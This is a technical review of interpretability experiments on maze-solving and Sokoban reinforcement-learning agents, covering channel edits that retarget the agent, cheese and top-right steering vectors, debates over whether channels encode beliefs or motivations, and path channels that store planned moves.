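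Mini and colleagues stress that editing more channels works better, even though the single-channel edit uses a larger value. But the values in the eleven-channel edit add up to 11.0, twice the 5.5 written into channel 55. If later layers roughly add up the channels' contributions, the eleven-channel edit could score better because its total is larger. The seven-channel edit makes this less likely, because its values add up to 16.1 and it still scores lower than the eleven-channel edit. Either the four extra channels (7, 42, 44 and 99) contribute something, or values closer to the normal range work better. Writing +1.0 into only the seven channels would distinguish these explanations.

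### Evidence for mechanisms outside the eleven channels

Writing a target into the eleven channels attracts the mouse less strongly than real cheese in the same place. Mini and colleagues take this to suggest that the network has other cheese-seeking mechanisms that they did not identify. If these channels were its only means of pursuing cheese, the written target should probably attract the mouse as strongly as the real cheese does.

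The edit could also be less effective because it poorly reproduces the activations that real cheese causes. Real cheese raises activations in a patch whose shape varies by channel, while the edit writes the same number at one position in every channel. That position can be half a square off, and the team tuned the edit's strength on one maze.

The experimenter could avoid these problems by running the network on the same maze with real cheese at the target, then copying the eleven channels from that run into the run without cheese. Everything after the studied layer depends on the image only through that layer's 128 channels, so copying all 128 would have exactly the same effect as placing the cheese, provided the mouse stands on the same square in both runs. If copying only the eleven had a weaker effect, the difference would have to come from the other 117, either alone or in combination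 with the eleven.

The earlier swaps of random channels gave no sign of cheese information outside the tracking channels, but a random draw of eleven from 117 could easily miss a few important ones. Any such channels might also be hard to recognize by eye, for example because their values drop at the cheese instead of rising.

### Where retargeting fails

Using the seven-channel edit, Mini and colleagues found that the mouse becomes harder to steer as the target gets further from the path between its starting corner and the top-right corner. The average score is about 0.9 for targets on the path, falls below 0.3 for targets 25 steps off it, and stays around 0.2 out to 50 steps. A mouse that chose evenly among its five actions would also score 0.2, so the edit gives little control when the target is that far from the path.

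One reason is probably that the mouse has to keep resisting its usual tendency. To reach a square on the top-right path, it only has to continue as normal. To reach a square deep in a side branch, it must leave the path at the right junction and then keep moving away from the corner at every step, although its unedited policy often favours turning back. Suppose the mouse takes the correct action with probability 0.9 on the path and 0.3 in the branch. For a target that needs 10 steps on the path and 30 in the branch, the score is

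$$\left(0.9^{10}\times 0.3^{30}\right)^{1/40}\approx 0.39$$

and it approaches 0.3 as the branch gets longer.

The edit still has some effect far from the path. The average ratio of edited to unedited scores stayed above 1 at every distance and was highest, at about 5, for targets fairly near the path. Only large mazes have squares very far from the path, so the figures for long distances are noisier and don't fully separate the effect of distance from that of maze size.

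In the maze from seed 0, retargeting worked reliably in the top half and less well in the bottom half, and other mazes seemed to follow the same pattern. A commenter on the original post asked how often an edit could send the mouse to the top-left or bottom-right of the largest mazes. Turner estimated off the cuff that changing around eleven activations would work 50% of the time for the top-left and about 14% for the bottom-right, but said he had not run the statistics.

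Some of these failures are expected if the edit affects the mouse the way real cheese does, because the unedited mouse often ignores cheese in the same places. A fair measure of the edit's success would compare it with real cheese at each square. For example, if the mouse went to real cheese in the bottom-right corner 15% of the time and to a written target there 14% of the time, the edit would be working almost perfectly at that square.

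It is unclear whether the agent is easier or harder to retarget in small mazes. The original post showed retargeting in three randomly generated mazes, which the team did not select for good results. The agent was hardly retargetable in one of them (seed 45,874), and the team remarked that a larger maze seemed to allow more control. In the later measurements on 100 mazes, however, the average score fell as mazes got larger.

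Both observations could be correct. Most squares in a small maze are close to the top-right path, so they score well even if the edit does nothing. The edit may also be too coarse to make much difference. The nine squares of a 3 × 3 maze map to four activations, so an experimenter can't target each square separately. Averaging the ratio of edited to unedited scores for each maze size would show how much control the edit adds.

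### Differences between channels 42, 55 and 88

Writing a high value into channel 88 has much the same effect as writing it into channel 55. Channel 42's high values follow the cheese just as visibly, but writing one in seems to influence the mouse only in certain parts of the maze, possibly including the top-right corner. The team said they didn't know how to use channel 42 reliably, or when its positive values strongly affect the mouse. They left it and three other tracking channels out of their "effective" group.

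It may seem odd that a channel in a convolutional network could matter in some places and not in others, since the next layers apply the same weights everywhere. One possible explanation is that its effect depends on other channels. Suppose a later unit computes

$$h=\max(0,\;a_{42}+b-6)$$

where *b* is the activation of some other channel at the same position. Writing $a_{42}=5.5$ then has no effect unless *b* is above 0.5. If *b* is high only near certain arrangements of walls, channel 42 will steer the mouse only there. Position can also matter directly once the network flattens its grids, because the linear layer that follows has separate weights for every position.

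Because of these differences, writing the same number into every channel that tracks the cheese may be too strong an edit for some channels and too weak for others. An experimenter could measure each channel's effect separately, for many targets, before editing several together.

The mouse usually still finds its way after an edit to channel 55 alone, so its basic ability to navigate doesn't seem to depend on the tracking channels agreeing. The team also considered that, if the network had used the cheese's position to work out where the top-right corner was, conflicting positions in channels 55 and 88 might have seriously impaired navigation.

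### Smoothing the negative values

To test whether the small variations among channel 55's negative values matter, the team replaced the whole channel with a grid that was −0.2 everywhere except at the target, where it was +5.6.

Retargeting worked about as well as with the single-activation edit, so it does not depend on the detailed pattern of negative values. The main difference was that the real cheese seemed to attract the agent slightly less, presumably because the artificial grid also erased the positive values at the cheese's location.

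The result was not a foregone conclusion, because the residual connection carries negative values past the next ReLU. If *x* is the output of the studied layer, the next residual block computes

$$y=x+F(\max(0,x))$$

where *F* stands for the block's convolutions and the ReLU between them. The sum *y* goes straight to the convolution at the start of the third IMPALA block, with no ReLU in between, so a value of −0.2 in *x* can affect that convolution's output and, through it, the mouse's action.

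The artificial grid keeps the background at −0.2, so the test covers only the variations around that level. The level itself could still matter, and setting the background to zero would test this. The team mentioned zeroing all the negative values and multiplying the whole channel by −1 as interesting edits, but did not describe the results. They judged the smoothing experiment by eye, so they could have missed a modest loss of control.

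### Does channel 55 encode a belief or a motivation?

The commenter on the original post who questioned calling channel 55 part of the mouse's motivation thought the channel was at least as likely to encode a belief. The commenter argued that when the cheese moves, the obvious thing to change is the agent's model of where the cheese is.

Peli Grietzer saw each channel as a gate to its own cheese-seeking computation. Channels such as 42 and 88 both encode the cheese's location, but they seem to start computations that make the mouse more likely to pursue it under slightly different conditions. On this view, the network doesn't have one record of the cheese's location that a separate motivation uses.

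Turner answered with the broad definition of motivation, under which changing the mouse's belief about the cheese also changes its motivation. He added that any motivation must consist of simple operations that don't look like motivation on their own, so someone who examines them one at a time may always feel that the real motivation is somewhere else.

The commenter agreed that motivation must reduce to simple operations and that changing the mouse's belief redirects the mouse, but doubted that editing beliefs would allow "scalable control" of more capable agents. If an agent is clever and makes complicated plans, there may be no reliable way to find a false belief that produces a general behaviour, such as putting the red balls in the blue basket. The commenter would reserve the word "values" for parts of an agent that do allow such control. A utility function is the classic example, though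 agents trained by reinforcement learning might not contain anything like one.

Turner agreed that editing beliefs would not give scalable control. He didn't think it was practical to steer a very advanced AI by retargeting it internally, and said he was more interested in how training produces motivations. The commenter had already said that the objection might not apply to research with that aim.

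By the end, the two sides disagreed mainly about terminology. The maze results fit the commenter's distinction fairly well. Writing into channel 55 lets an experimenter specify a place, but not a kind of behaviour such as avoiding cheese or exploring dead ends, and the mouse's other tendencies still influence whether it goes there. An edit closer to "values" would change what an agent pursues without specifying a location. According to *How Does an Agent with Multiple Goals Choose a Target?*, adding the same number at every position in a channel can completely redirect the agent that collects keys and gems in Heist. Because the addition is uniform, it can't work by placing a false object at one spot.

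There is also a factual question behind the terminology, which is whether the channels represent only the cheese's location or also how strongly the mouse will pursue it. Several experiments could help to answer it:

- **Compare pursued and ignored cheese.** The experimenter would collect mazes with the cheese at the same position in the image, some where the mouse goes to it and some where it doesn't. If channel 55 is equally high at the cheese in both groups, it behaves like a record of location. If higher values predict pursuit, the channel already reflects part of the mouse's preference.
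- **Check the value head.** A belief about the cheese should affect the network's estimate of future reward as well as its actions. The experimenter would move real cheese, record how the estimate changes, and see whether a written target has the same effect. The change may be small, because with a discount factor of 0.999, cheese 20 steps closer is worth only about 2% more.
- **Reverse the goal.** After further training that penalizes the mouse for touching cheese, a belief about its location would still be useful. If channel 55 still tracks the cheese and a written target now repels the mouse, the channel carries location information that can serve opposite goals. The experimenter would have to let the early layers change during this training, since freezing them would guarantee that channel 55 kept tracking the cheese.
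- **Follow the edit to the direction channels.** The experimenter would write targets that require a move up and record channel 121, the "go up" channel from Betley's *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network*. If the written value is always the same but channel 121 rises only when the mouse obeys, the network settles whether to pursue the target somewhere between the two layers.

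Grietzer's account needs a separate test, which could compare the effects of writing the same target into channel 42 and channel 88 at matched strengths. If all the tracking channels feed a single belief, the effects should be similar. If each channel attracts the mouse under different conditions, and those conditions stay the same in new mazes, it becomes more plausible that the agent has several separate cheese-seeking computations. The weaker, more local effect of channel 42 suggests separate computations, but the team tried it in only a few mazes and did not match its strength to that of the other channels.

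## Adding and subtracting differences between forward passes

Writing a target into a channel requires knowing which channel to edit. The first edit Mini and colleagues tried was cruder and didn't require this knowledge. They recorded the activations of the whole layer they were studying, with and without cheese in the maze, then subtracted the difference on every forward pass. Turner suggested this edit after reading about a "truth vector" in language models, and it later helped the team shorten the list of channels to inspect.

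### The cheese vector

Let $A(m,c,x)$ be the layer's 32,768 activations for maze *m*, with the cheese at *c* and the mouse at *x*. If $x_0$ is the starting square and ∅ means no cheese, the cheese vector is

$$v=A(m,c,x_0)-A(m,\varnothing,x_0)$$

and the edited activations are

$$A'(m,c,x)=A(m,c,x)+\alpha v$$

Setting α to −1 subtracts the vector and setting it to +1 adds it. The experimenter computes *v* once per maze and applies it wherever the mouse goes, so it works like an extra constant in the layer. The team tried other values of α, but they made no appreciable difference.

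The original post by Mini and colleagues illustrates this with an imaginary network with only two activations. When the mouse is at the start, the activations are (1, 3) with cheese and (0, 2) without, so the cheese vector is (1, 1). If the activations would normally be (0, 0) when the mouse is in the top-right corner, subtracting the vector changes them to (−1, −1), and the remaining layers run on those values.

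At the starting square, subtraction restores the no-cheese activations exactly, since (1, 3) − (1, 1) = (0, 2). Elsewhere it may not. In the example, (−1, −1) is correct only if the network would have computed those values with the mouse in the corner and no cheese in the maze. Writing $C(x)=A(m,c,x)-A(m,\varnothing,x)$ for the cheese's effect on the layer when the mouse is at *x*, the vector *v* equals $C(x_0)$, and

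$$A(m,c,x)-v=A(m,\varnothing,x)+\left[C(x)-C(x_0)\right]$$

The term in brackets is the error. It is zero if the cheese changes the layer in the same way wherever the mouse stands.

The mouse and the cheese each affect only a limited block of activations, so no activation depends on both if they are more than about sixteen maze squares apart, horizontally or vertically. If the mouse's starting square and current square are both that far from the cheese, the network's design guarantees that subtracting the vector is identical to removing the cheese. The edit is a real test only when at least one of those squares is within about sixteen squares of the cheese both horizontally and vertically.

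The error may be small there too. *Exploring shard-like behavior*, a 2024 study of the same network, measured the size of $C(x)$ in each layer as the mouse moved diagonally away from the cheese in an empty 15 × 15 maze. The size hardly changed in the earlier layers, and began to depend on the distance only in the first residual block of the third IMPALA block, which comes after the studied layer. This helps explain why a vector computed at the start works elsewhere, although two differences of the same size can point in different directions, and the agent never saw an empty maze in training.

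### What subtracting the vector does

Mini and colleagues tested the subtraction in 100 mazes. At the decision square, the median probability of taking the path to the cheese fell from 0.81 to 0.03. The probability of taking the path to the corner rose substantially, and the probabilities of other actions barely changed, so the edit redirected the mouse without otherwise disrupting its behavior. The probability of taking the path to the cheese rose noticeably in only one maze, by 0.005.

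To test whether any disturbance of this size would stop the mouse from pursuing cheese, the team added random numbers similar in magnitude to the cheese vector's entries. The mouse's policy became somewhat incoherent. This makes a general disturbance an unlikely explanation, but the control is crude. If the noise covered the whole layer, it also disturbed activations that the cheese vector doesn't change, such as those that encode distant walls. A shuffled control like Kousar and Zia's would be a closer match.

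They first hypothesized that the vector represented a general motivation to seek cheese, so adding it should have made the mouse pursue cheese more. But adding it had almost no effect. Half the mazes started with probabilities at or below 0.81, so there was room for an increase.

Grietzer suggested instead that the vector changes whether the network detects cheese at one location. Subtracting it would signal that nothing is there, while adding it would duplicate the signal for cheese the network had already detected. If so, a vector from one maze should work in another where the cheese is at the same position in the image.

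The vector from seed 0 also made the mouse ignore cheese in the maze from seed 795, which has different walls and colours but the same cheese position. The unedited mouse was only weakly attracted to the cheese there, so the edit had little attraction to remove. The same vector did nothing in the maze from seed 3. The team found that a vector often transfers to another maze if the cheese is within about two squares of its original position in each direction. Two maze squares are only about 1.3 positions on the activation grid, so the two patches of cheese-related activations would still largely overlap.

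If the hypothesis is right, subtracting the vector should also affect the mouse the same way as removing the cheese from the maze. The vector fields for the two interventions were practically identical for seeds 0 and 12, but they differed for seed 7 and a few other mazes. Mini and colleagues conclude that hiding the cheese is a good but incomplete description of what the vector does.

The error term could explain the exception. The maze from seed 7 is U-shaped, which is the only shape a 3 × 3 maze can have. If the maze is 3 × 3, the mouse is always close to the cheese, and the cheese's effect on the layer could change with every step.

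### Does the layer encode a goal or just the image?

A commenter under the original post by Mini and colleagues imagined making the same subtraction in the input image. The two images differ only in the cheese's pixels, so subtracting the difference would erase the cheese. The commenter expected the edit to work at any layer that still mostly decodes the image, and to stop working where the network begins to plan its moves.

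If erasing pixels has the same effect as the subtraction, the subtraction's success is evidence that the layer encodes the cheese separately from the mouse's position, but not that it encodes a goal.

The edit may well fail late in the network, where Betley found the direction channels. Suppose the cheese makes an "up" channel more active when the mouse is at the start. Subtracting that extra activation wherever the mouse is would discourage moves up, even on squares where the path to the cheese leads right.

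Turner says he subtracted the cheese vector at every available layer and picked the one that seemed interesting. In the comments on *Maze-solving agents*, a forum post from March 2023, he recalled that it was the only layer with good results, but added that he hadn't checked recently.

His recollection is plausible for late layers but hard to explain for the earliest ones. In the earliest layers, the mouse and the cheese affect much smaller blocks of activations, so the error should be zero unless the mouse is close to the cheese, and subtraction should work almost as well as erasing the cheese. Repeating the 100-maze test at each layer would settle this and show where the cheese's contribution starts to depend on the mouse's position. The measurements in *Exploring shard-like behavior* suggest that it starts in the third IMPALA block.

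### The top-right vector

One of Turner's colleagues objected that if this kind of edit worked in general, the maze agent should have more than one such vector. Turner had already looked for others without success. He then used Grietzer's observation that the mouse is more strongly drawn to the top-right when the furthest square it can reach there is closer to the corner.

Turner took a maze *m* and made a copy, $m^{+}$, with an added path to the extreme top-right. With the mouse at the start and the cheese unchanged, the top-right vector is

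$$u=A(m^{+},c,x_0)-A(m,c,x_0)$$

The mouse must be able to reach the new corner square. In Turner's experience, opening an isolated square there doesn't work.

The formula in the paper by Mini and colleagues reverses the two terms and also leaves the cheese out of the modified maze. The caption of their illustration matches Turner's version, so the formula is probably a mistake. Taken literally, it gives roughly $v-u$. Adding that means adding the cheese vector and subtracting the top-right vector, neither of which has much effect, so a reader who followed the printed formula could wrongly conclude that the method fails.

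In the maze from seed 0, the mouse normally stops short of the top-right corner, but it reaches the corner when the vector is added. Across 100 mazes, adding the vector clearly increased the probability of the action leading toward the corner at the decision square. The effect was usually weaker in small mazes, and the vector had no effect in the 3 × 3 maze from seed 1.

Turner also varied the coefficient in the maze from seed 0:

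| Coefficient | Effect on the mouse |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | Minor |
| 1 | Strongly attracted to the top-right corner |
| 5 | Goes up instead of down in the rightmost column |
| 10 | Mostly unaffected, but more likely to go up in the rightmost column |
| 20 | Much more likely to go down or left on every square |

Doubling the coefficient from 0.5 to 1 strengthens the attraction, but further increases add little, and at 20 the policy breaks down. Turner was surprised that the mouse still behaved fairly sensibly at 10.

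The vector often transfers between mazes. The vector from seed 0 sent the mouse to the corner in the maze from seed 2. In the maze from seed 28, it made the mouse go up and then right, but not quite to the corner. The vector from the tiny maze of seed 1 attracted the mouse to the middle of the much larger maze from seed 60, probably because the top-right of a tiny, centred maze is near the middle of a large one. If so, the vector marks a place in the image rather than encoding a general instruction to go to the top-right.

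### Why adding and subtracting differ

Subtracting the top-right vector doesn't make the mouse avoid the corner, just as adding the cheese vector doesn't make it pursue cheese more. Turner said he didn't know why.

Commenters on *Maze-solving agents* proposed that the top-right vector changes what the network perceives, not what it values. The vector is the difference between the network's activations on a maze with a path to the corner and on one without it, so adding it could create the illusion of a path. One commenter noted that this would explain the asymmetry between adding and subtracting the vector, because subtracting a path that isn't there should do nothing. Mini and colleagues hypothesize instead that the network tracks the priority of going to the corner and that the vector raises it.

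Another commenter replied that if the vector represents a tendency to go to the top-right, subtracting it should weaken the attraction whether or not the maze has such a path. Subtracting a vector that represents a path should do nothing, so the failure of subtraction favours the path interpretation at this layer. The commenter suggested trying the same edit at a later layer, which might represent the tendency more directly.

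A ReLU could produce this behaviour. Suppose a later unit computes $\max(0,p)$, where *p* is positive when there is a path to the corner and zero when there isn't. When there is no path, adding to *p* activates the unit, but subtracting from *p* leaves its output at zero.

This doesn't explain why adding the cheese vector fails. A ReLU has no upper limit, so a unit that real cheese has already activated should become more active. The failure is more puzzling given the retargeting experiments, where a value of 5.5 in channel 55 worked better than the normal 0.6. Perhaps real cheese, unlike a false target, has no conflicting signals to outweigh.

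The same commenter suggested a cheap way to investigate. Let *f* be the next few layers and *a* the activations at the studied layer. The experimenter would add different multiples of the two vectors and record

$$D(s,t)=f(a+sv+tu)-f(a)$$

If $D(0,t)$ is a straight line through zero, adding and subtracting the top-right vector have opposite effects on those layers. A bend at zero would point to the operation that makes the two effects differ.

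It would also test whether the vectors combine additively, which would mean that

$$D(s,t)=D(s,0)+D(0,t)$$

Mini and colleagues subtracted the cheese vector and added the top-right vector at the same time. They had thought the vectors might interfere with each other, but the mouse ignored the cheese and went to the corner. This was a fairly easy test, because both edits favour the corner over the cheese and they change the layer mainly in different parts of the grid. Combining two vectors that attract the mouse to different places would be harder.

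### Other agents and language models

The agent trained with cheese in the 5 × 5 region might have been unusually easy to edit, so Turner tried the cheese vector on the other fourteen maze agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained. He had avoided looking at results from these agents, and he first recorded an 80% chance that subtracting the vector would visibly work on at least seven of them. He counted it as working if it substantially reduced the number of arrows pointing to the cheese in mazes where the agent normally went to it.

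It worked on nearly all of them:

- The 1 × 1 agent never goes out of its way for cheese, so there was no cheese-seeking to remove.
- The 2 × 2 agent rarely does, which made its result ambiguous.
- The other twelve showed the effect, though less cleanly in the 14 × 14 agent, where Turner thought a smaller coefficient might work better.

Adding the vector increased cheese-seeking in the 6 × 6 agent on seed 0, so addition doesn't always fail.

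Turner judged these results by eye. They are weak evidence about other kinds of network, because all fifteen agents share an architecture and a training method. They also don't show that each agent has its own set of cheese-tracking channels, because the method doesn't identify individual channels.

Similar edits are now common in language models, where they are called steering vectors. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) describes the usual method, which subtracts the average activations for one set of texts from those for a contrasting set. It credits work by Turner and others that came after Mini and colleagues' paper, which itself cites steering vectors for language models from 2022. In 2026 researchers were still studying how these vectors act (*What Drives Representation Steering?*, 2026) and which activations to compute them from (*Where Steering Signals Come From*,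 2026).

Averaging could improve the cheese vector too. The experimenter would compute $C(x)$ with the mouse on each open square in turn, then subtract the mean, which has the smallest average squared error of any fixed vector. *Policy Gradient Steering* (2026) similarly uses many time steps. For an agent that can take either of two routes to its goal, it contrasts activations from successful runs along one route with those from successful runs along the other.

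### Testing the eleven channels separately

The cheese and top-right vectors change all 128 channels. Their success supports the claim that the studied layer carries information about the cheese and the corner. But it can't show that the eleven cheese-tracking channels matter more than the rest, because subtracting the cheese vector might work just as well with those channels left out.

It would be simple to find out. The cheese vector splits into two parts,

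$$v=v_{11}+v_{117}$$

where $v_{11}$ keeps the entries for the eleven channels and sets all others to zero, and $v_{117}$ does the reverse. The experimenter would subtract each part alone, then the whole vector, and compare the drop in the cheese-ward probability at decision squares.

| Effect of subtracting $v_{11}$ | Effect of subtracting $v_{117}$ | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Small | The eleven channels carry most of the signal that the mouse uses |
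| Small | Large | Other channels matter more |
| Large | Large | The mouse needs signals from both groups |
| Small | Small | Either group is enough to keep the mouse seeking cheese |

The experimenter should use new mazes in which the unedited mouse favours the cheese, and should also try other groups of eleven channels whose part of the vector is about as large as $v_{11}$. Replacing the channels' values with their no-cheese values separately for each position of the mouse would also remove the error term.

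No one appears to have published this test. In the comments under the original post by Mini and colleagues, Turner guessed that combining the cheese vector with edits to about eleven activations might improve retargeting, but he hadn't measured it. That combination would still change the whole layer, so it wouldn't separate the two groups of channels either.

The probes in *Exploring shard-like behavior* suggest that information about the cheese is concentrated in a few activations. In an empty maze, a probe needed only one activation from the studied layer to detect accurately whether cheese was present, but more than 50 from the residual block before it. The probes don't show which activations the mouse's behaviour depends on.

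*Where Steering Signals Come From* ran a comparable test on language models. It removed the part of a steering vector that lay along one direction, which the study associated with carrying out the task. In one model, Gemma-2-9B-IT, the average success rate fell from 0.281 to 0.208, about three-quarters of its original value. In the maze network, removing the eleven channels' part of the cheese vector would similarly measure how much the edit depends on them.

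## Repeating the procedure on other grid-world agents

The eleven cheese-tracking channels belong to a single network. Turner's cheese vector also worked on most of the other maze agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained, but he didn't search those agents for channels. No 2026 paper appears to have repeated the search on another maze agent. The closest comparison comes from Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, where two groups found information inside an agent that they could read and edit.

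Convolution makes it likely that some channels in a new convolutional agent will follow objects. The Sokoban results suggest also looking for channels that hold the agent's future moves. Most of the channels that researchers could label in the Sokoban agent hold these moves, and only a few hold the positions of its targets.

### A Sokoban agent with memory

In Sokoban, the agent pushes four boxes onto four target squares in a small walled grid. It cannot pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there and can make the level unsolvable. Playing well therefore requires looking several moves ahead.

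Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined a network that had learned the game from 900,000 levels. Its input is an image with one pixel per square. The main part of the network is a stack of three convolutional layers with memory, called ConvLSTMs. Each layer keeps 32 channels from one move to the next and updates them using the new image and the old values. If $x_t$ is the image at step *t* and $h_t$ stands for all the remembered channels, the update has the form

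$$h_t=F(x_t,h_{t-1})$$

The network runs the whole stack three times before each move, and each run is called a tick. The grids never shrink, so every channel has one activation per square of the level.

### Channels that store future moves

Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels by hand and sorted them into groups. They then edited activations to change the agent's action and counted how often this worked over 10,000 moves.

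| Group | Channels | What the activations mark | Edits that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | Squares from which a box will move in a given direction | 86.3% |
| Agent movement | 10 | Squares from which the agent will move in a given direction | 53.2% |
| Combined path | 29 | Future moves in two or more directions | Not given |
| Next action, local | 4 | The next move, at the agent's square | 98.9% |
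| Next action, pooled | 4 | The next move, across the whole grid | 99.7% |
| Objects | 8 | Mostly targets, sometimes boxes or the agent | Not given |
| No label | 21 | Unclear | Not given |

The 59 channels in the top three rows are the path channels. Suppose the agent is going to push a box down twice and then right twice. A box-down channel is active on the two squares from which the box will move down, and a box-right channel is active on the two squares from which it will move right. Together, the channels show the box's route before it has moved.

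Channels that represent the same direction are not always interchangeable. Some mainly predict moves within the next ten steps, and others predict moves roughly ten to fifty steps ahead. The agent needs both kinds when two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, because a long-term channel has to store the later move until the earlier one is over. The eleven channels in the maze network may also be less redundant than they look.

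The search was harder than in the maze because many channels are shifted by a square or two relative to the level, and some mark a planned move with negative values. To find the shifts, Taufeeque and colleagues fitted a linear regression that predicts each channel from the objects in the image and the agent's future moves. They tried every shift of up to two squares in each direction and kept the one with the smallest error.

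The same regression helps distinguish a channel that stores a route from one that stores an object's position. For box-movement channels, the average correlation between predicted and actual activations was 21% when the regression used only the objects in the image, and 66% when it also used the future moves. For object channels, the correlation rose only from 71% to 77%. For unlabelled channels, it rose from 16% to 40%, so some of them may also hold parts of the plan.

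### How the network extends a route

Some of the network's kernels, the arrays of weights in its convolutions, start a route by activating path channels near boxes, targets and the agent. Other kernels, which Taufeeque and colleagues call plan extension kernels, lengthen the route.

As a simplified example, let *r* be a box-right channel and *d* a box-down channel, with rows *i* counted downwards and columns *j* counted to the right. The kernels change the box-right channel by roughly

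$$\Delta r(i,j)=a\,r(i,j-1)+b\,r(i,j+1)+c\,d(i-1,j)$$

where *a*, *b* and *c* are positive weights. The *a* term extends the route forwards, since a box that moves right from column *j* − 1 arrives in column *j* and can move right again. The *b* term works backwards from a later push to one that could come before it. The *c* term allows a turn, because a box that moves down from the row above arrives at this square. The weights for going straight are larger than those for turning, so a route tends to continue straight until something blocks it.

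Walls produce negative values in the path channels. The extension kernels also spread these negative values along the route, which weakens a dead-end path and lets an alternative replace it. If two directions are active at the same square, their short-term channels suppress each other until the stronger one dominates.

The network then converts the finished route for a box into a route for the agent. For example, one agent-down channel copies a box-down channel and shifts it up one square, to where the agent must stand to push the box down. The next-action channels pick out the move at the agent's current square, and the final layers turn it into an action.

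This description simplifies the network, which passes these sums through several gates that multiply or limit them. The neat pattern appears in averages over many kernels, but most of the individual kernels that Taufeeque and colleagues show are shifted or have extra active squares.

### What the Sokoban edits tested

To check that the path channels carry the plan from one move to the next, Taufeeque and colleagues set the channels' remembered values to zero and let the network recompute them from the current image and the other channels. This removes what a channel has stored but keeps what the network can recompute, so the channel's activations stay closer to their normal range than if they were held at zero.

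On levels of medium difficulty, erasing the memory of all 59 path channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing the memory of the 37 other channels lowered it by 10.5%. Erasing the memory of a random 37 path channels still lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't explain the difference. The comparison doesn't control for how strongly each group affects later layers in general, which could also differ.

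The box-movement result is better evidence about planning than the high scores for the next-action channels. The next-action channels sit just before the output, so editing them is close to choosing the action directly. The agent-movement channels may have scored lower because they matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test included moves when it was.

Other edits tested the proposed mechanisms:

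- **Dead ends.** Taufeeque and colleagues looked for moments when part of a plan lost over half its activation beside a square with a negative value. They made the negative value positive, and the neighbouring part of the plan then kept its activation in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. Negative values in short-term channels also have other uses, such as suppressing rival directions.
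- **Competing routes.** In a level with two equally good routes, they removed the connections between the box-down and box-right channels. Both routes then stayed active.
- **Long routes.** On one family of zigzag levels, the original network fails above 15 × 15 because its planned route fades with distance. Multiplying the weights that update the hidden state by 1.2 let it solve these levels up to 25 × 25. A factor of 1.4 was less stable, and the plan got stuck in a loop on a 40 × 40 level.

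They also found path channels and extension kernels in four more networks with the same design but different random starting weights. They labelled the channels in these networks automatically, using a method that recovered the box and agent channels of the hand-labelled network with an F1 score of 73.7%. (F1 combines missed and false detections, and 100% is perfect.) This is a stronger replication than the maze network has had, though it covers only one architecture and one game. The account also doesn't explain when the agent switches between boxes, or why a small and seemingly irrelevant change to a level sometimes changes the plan.

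### Finding plans with probes

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) had already found plans in a similar Sokoban agent without assigning meanings to individual channels. They trained linear probes to predict, for each square, whether the agent would next step onto it and from which direction, and whether it would next push a box off it and in which direction. Each probe used only the 32 activations at that square. Probes that also used the activations at the eight neighbouring squares did hardly any better, so the agent stores this information locally.

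A probe has a vector of weights for each answer, and adding that vector to the activations at a square should make the network represent that answer there. Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the vector for "never" on the short route and the vector for the direction they wanted at the start of the long route. An edit counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route.

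| Layer | Agent's route, probe vector | Agent's route, random vector | Box's route, probe vector | Box's route, random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors were about as large as the real ones, and they often succeeded. Any disturbance on the short route may divert the agent, so a success rate means little without this control. The random results varied widely, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points over five random probes. The evidence is strongest in the third layer and weakest for boxes in the first.

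Bush and colleagues' success rates aren't comparable with those of Taufeeque and colleagues, whose edits had to change only one move to count as successful. Taufeeque and colleagues also tested probes on their own measure, and found that edits based on probes worked 82.5% of the time for box movement and 20.7% for agent movement, compared with 86.3% and 53.2% for edits to the labelled channels. They argue that probes also put weight on channels that merely correlate with the plan. The agent-movement scores support this, but the gap for boxes is only slightly larger than the stated uncertainties.

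Starting with probes still makes sense when single channels are hard to interpret. If a probe succeeds, the experimenter can check which channels it relies on and then edit those channels separately.

### From target to action

In the maze network, the cheese-tracking channels mark the target, and Betley's direction channels near the output correspond to moves. Nobody has described how the network gets from the target to a move. The account of the Sokoban agent includes the intermediate steps, from targets and boxes to a route, then to the agent's own path and its next move.

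An experimenter who writes into channel 55 sets a destination, but the mouse may not go there. Writing into a path channel can instead specify which way a box should leave a particular square.

The maze network might also represent routes, and the regression from the Sokoban study could be used to look for them. For each open square, the experimenter would record whether the mouse later crosses it and in which direction, then test whether these future moves help predict a channel's activations once the walls, cheese and mouse position are known. The network has no memory, so it would have to recompute any such route on every forward pass.

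### Two newer sets of maze agents

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 298 convolutional agents to reach objects of a particular colour and shape. Some learned one goal and others learned two in succession, with or without a distractor object in the maze. They then put each agent in mazes containing two objects and recorded which it reached first, running 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs of objects. By fitting a single score per object, they could predict the more frequent choice in about 90% of held-out pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and preferences from the first stage of training often survived the second.

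They inferred these preferences from behaviour and did not look for them in the activations. The agents would suit a channel search well because the network has only three convolutional layers, with 160 channels in total. With two objects present, the search could also compare each channel's response to the preferred object and the ignored one, which the cheese maze does not allow. A channel that responds equally to both detects objects in general, while one that responds much more to the preferred object may reflect part of the preference. In agents trained in two stages, the same comparison could show whether channels for the first goal survive.

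The choice between distant objects must happen late in this network. The layer sizes that Brown and Young list imply that each activation in the last convolutional layer depends on a patch of image 36 pixels wide, or just over two maze squares. No channel there can compare objects on opposite sides of the maze, so the layer probably contains object detectors but no counterpart to Betley's direction channels. The 512 units of the next layer are the first that can combine information from the whole image.

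One of the earlier measures also can't be used in their mazes. Each square is a wall with probability 0.2, independently of the others, so there can be several shortest paths to an object and no unique decision square. An experimenter would instead have to add the probabilities of all moves that shorten the distance to an object, or count how often the agent reaches each object.

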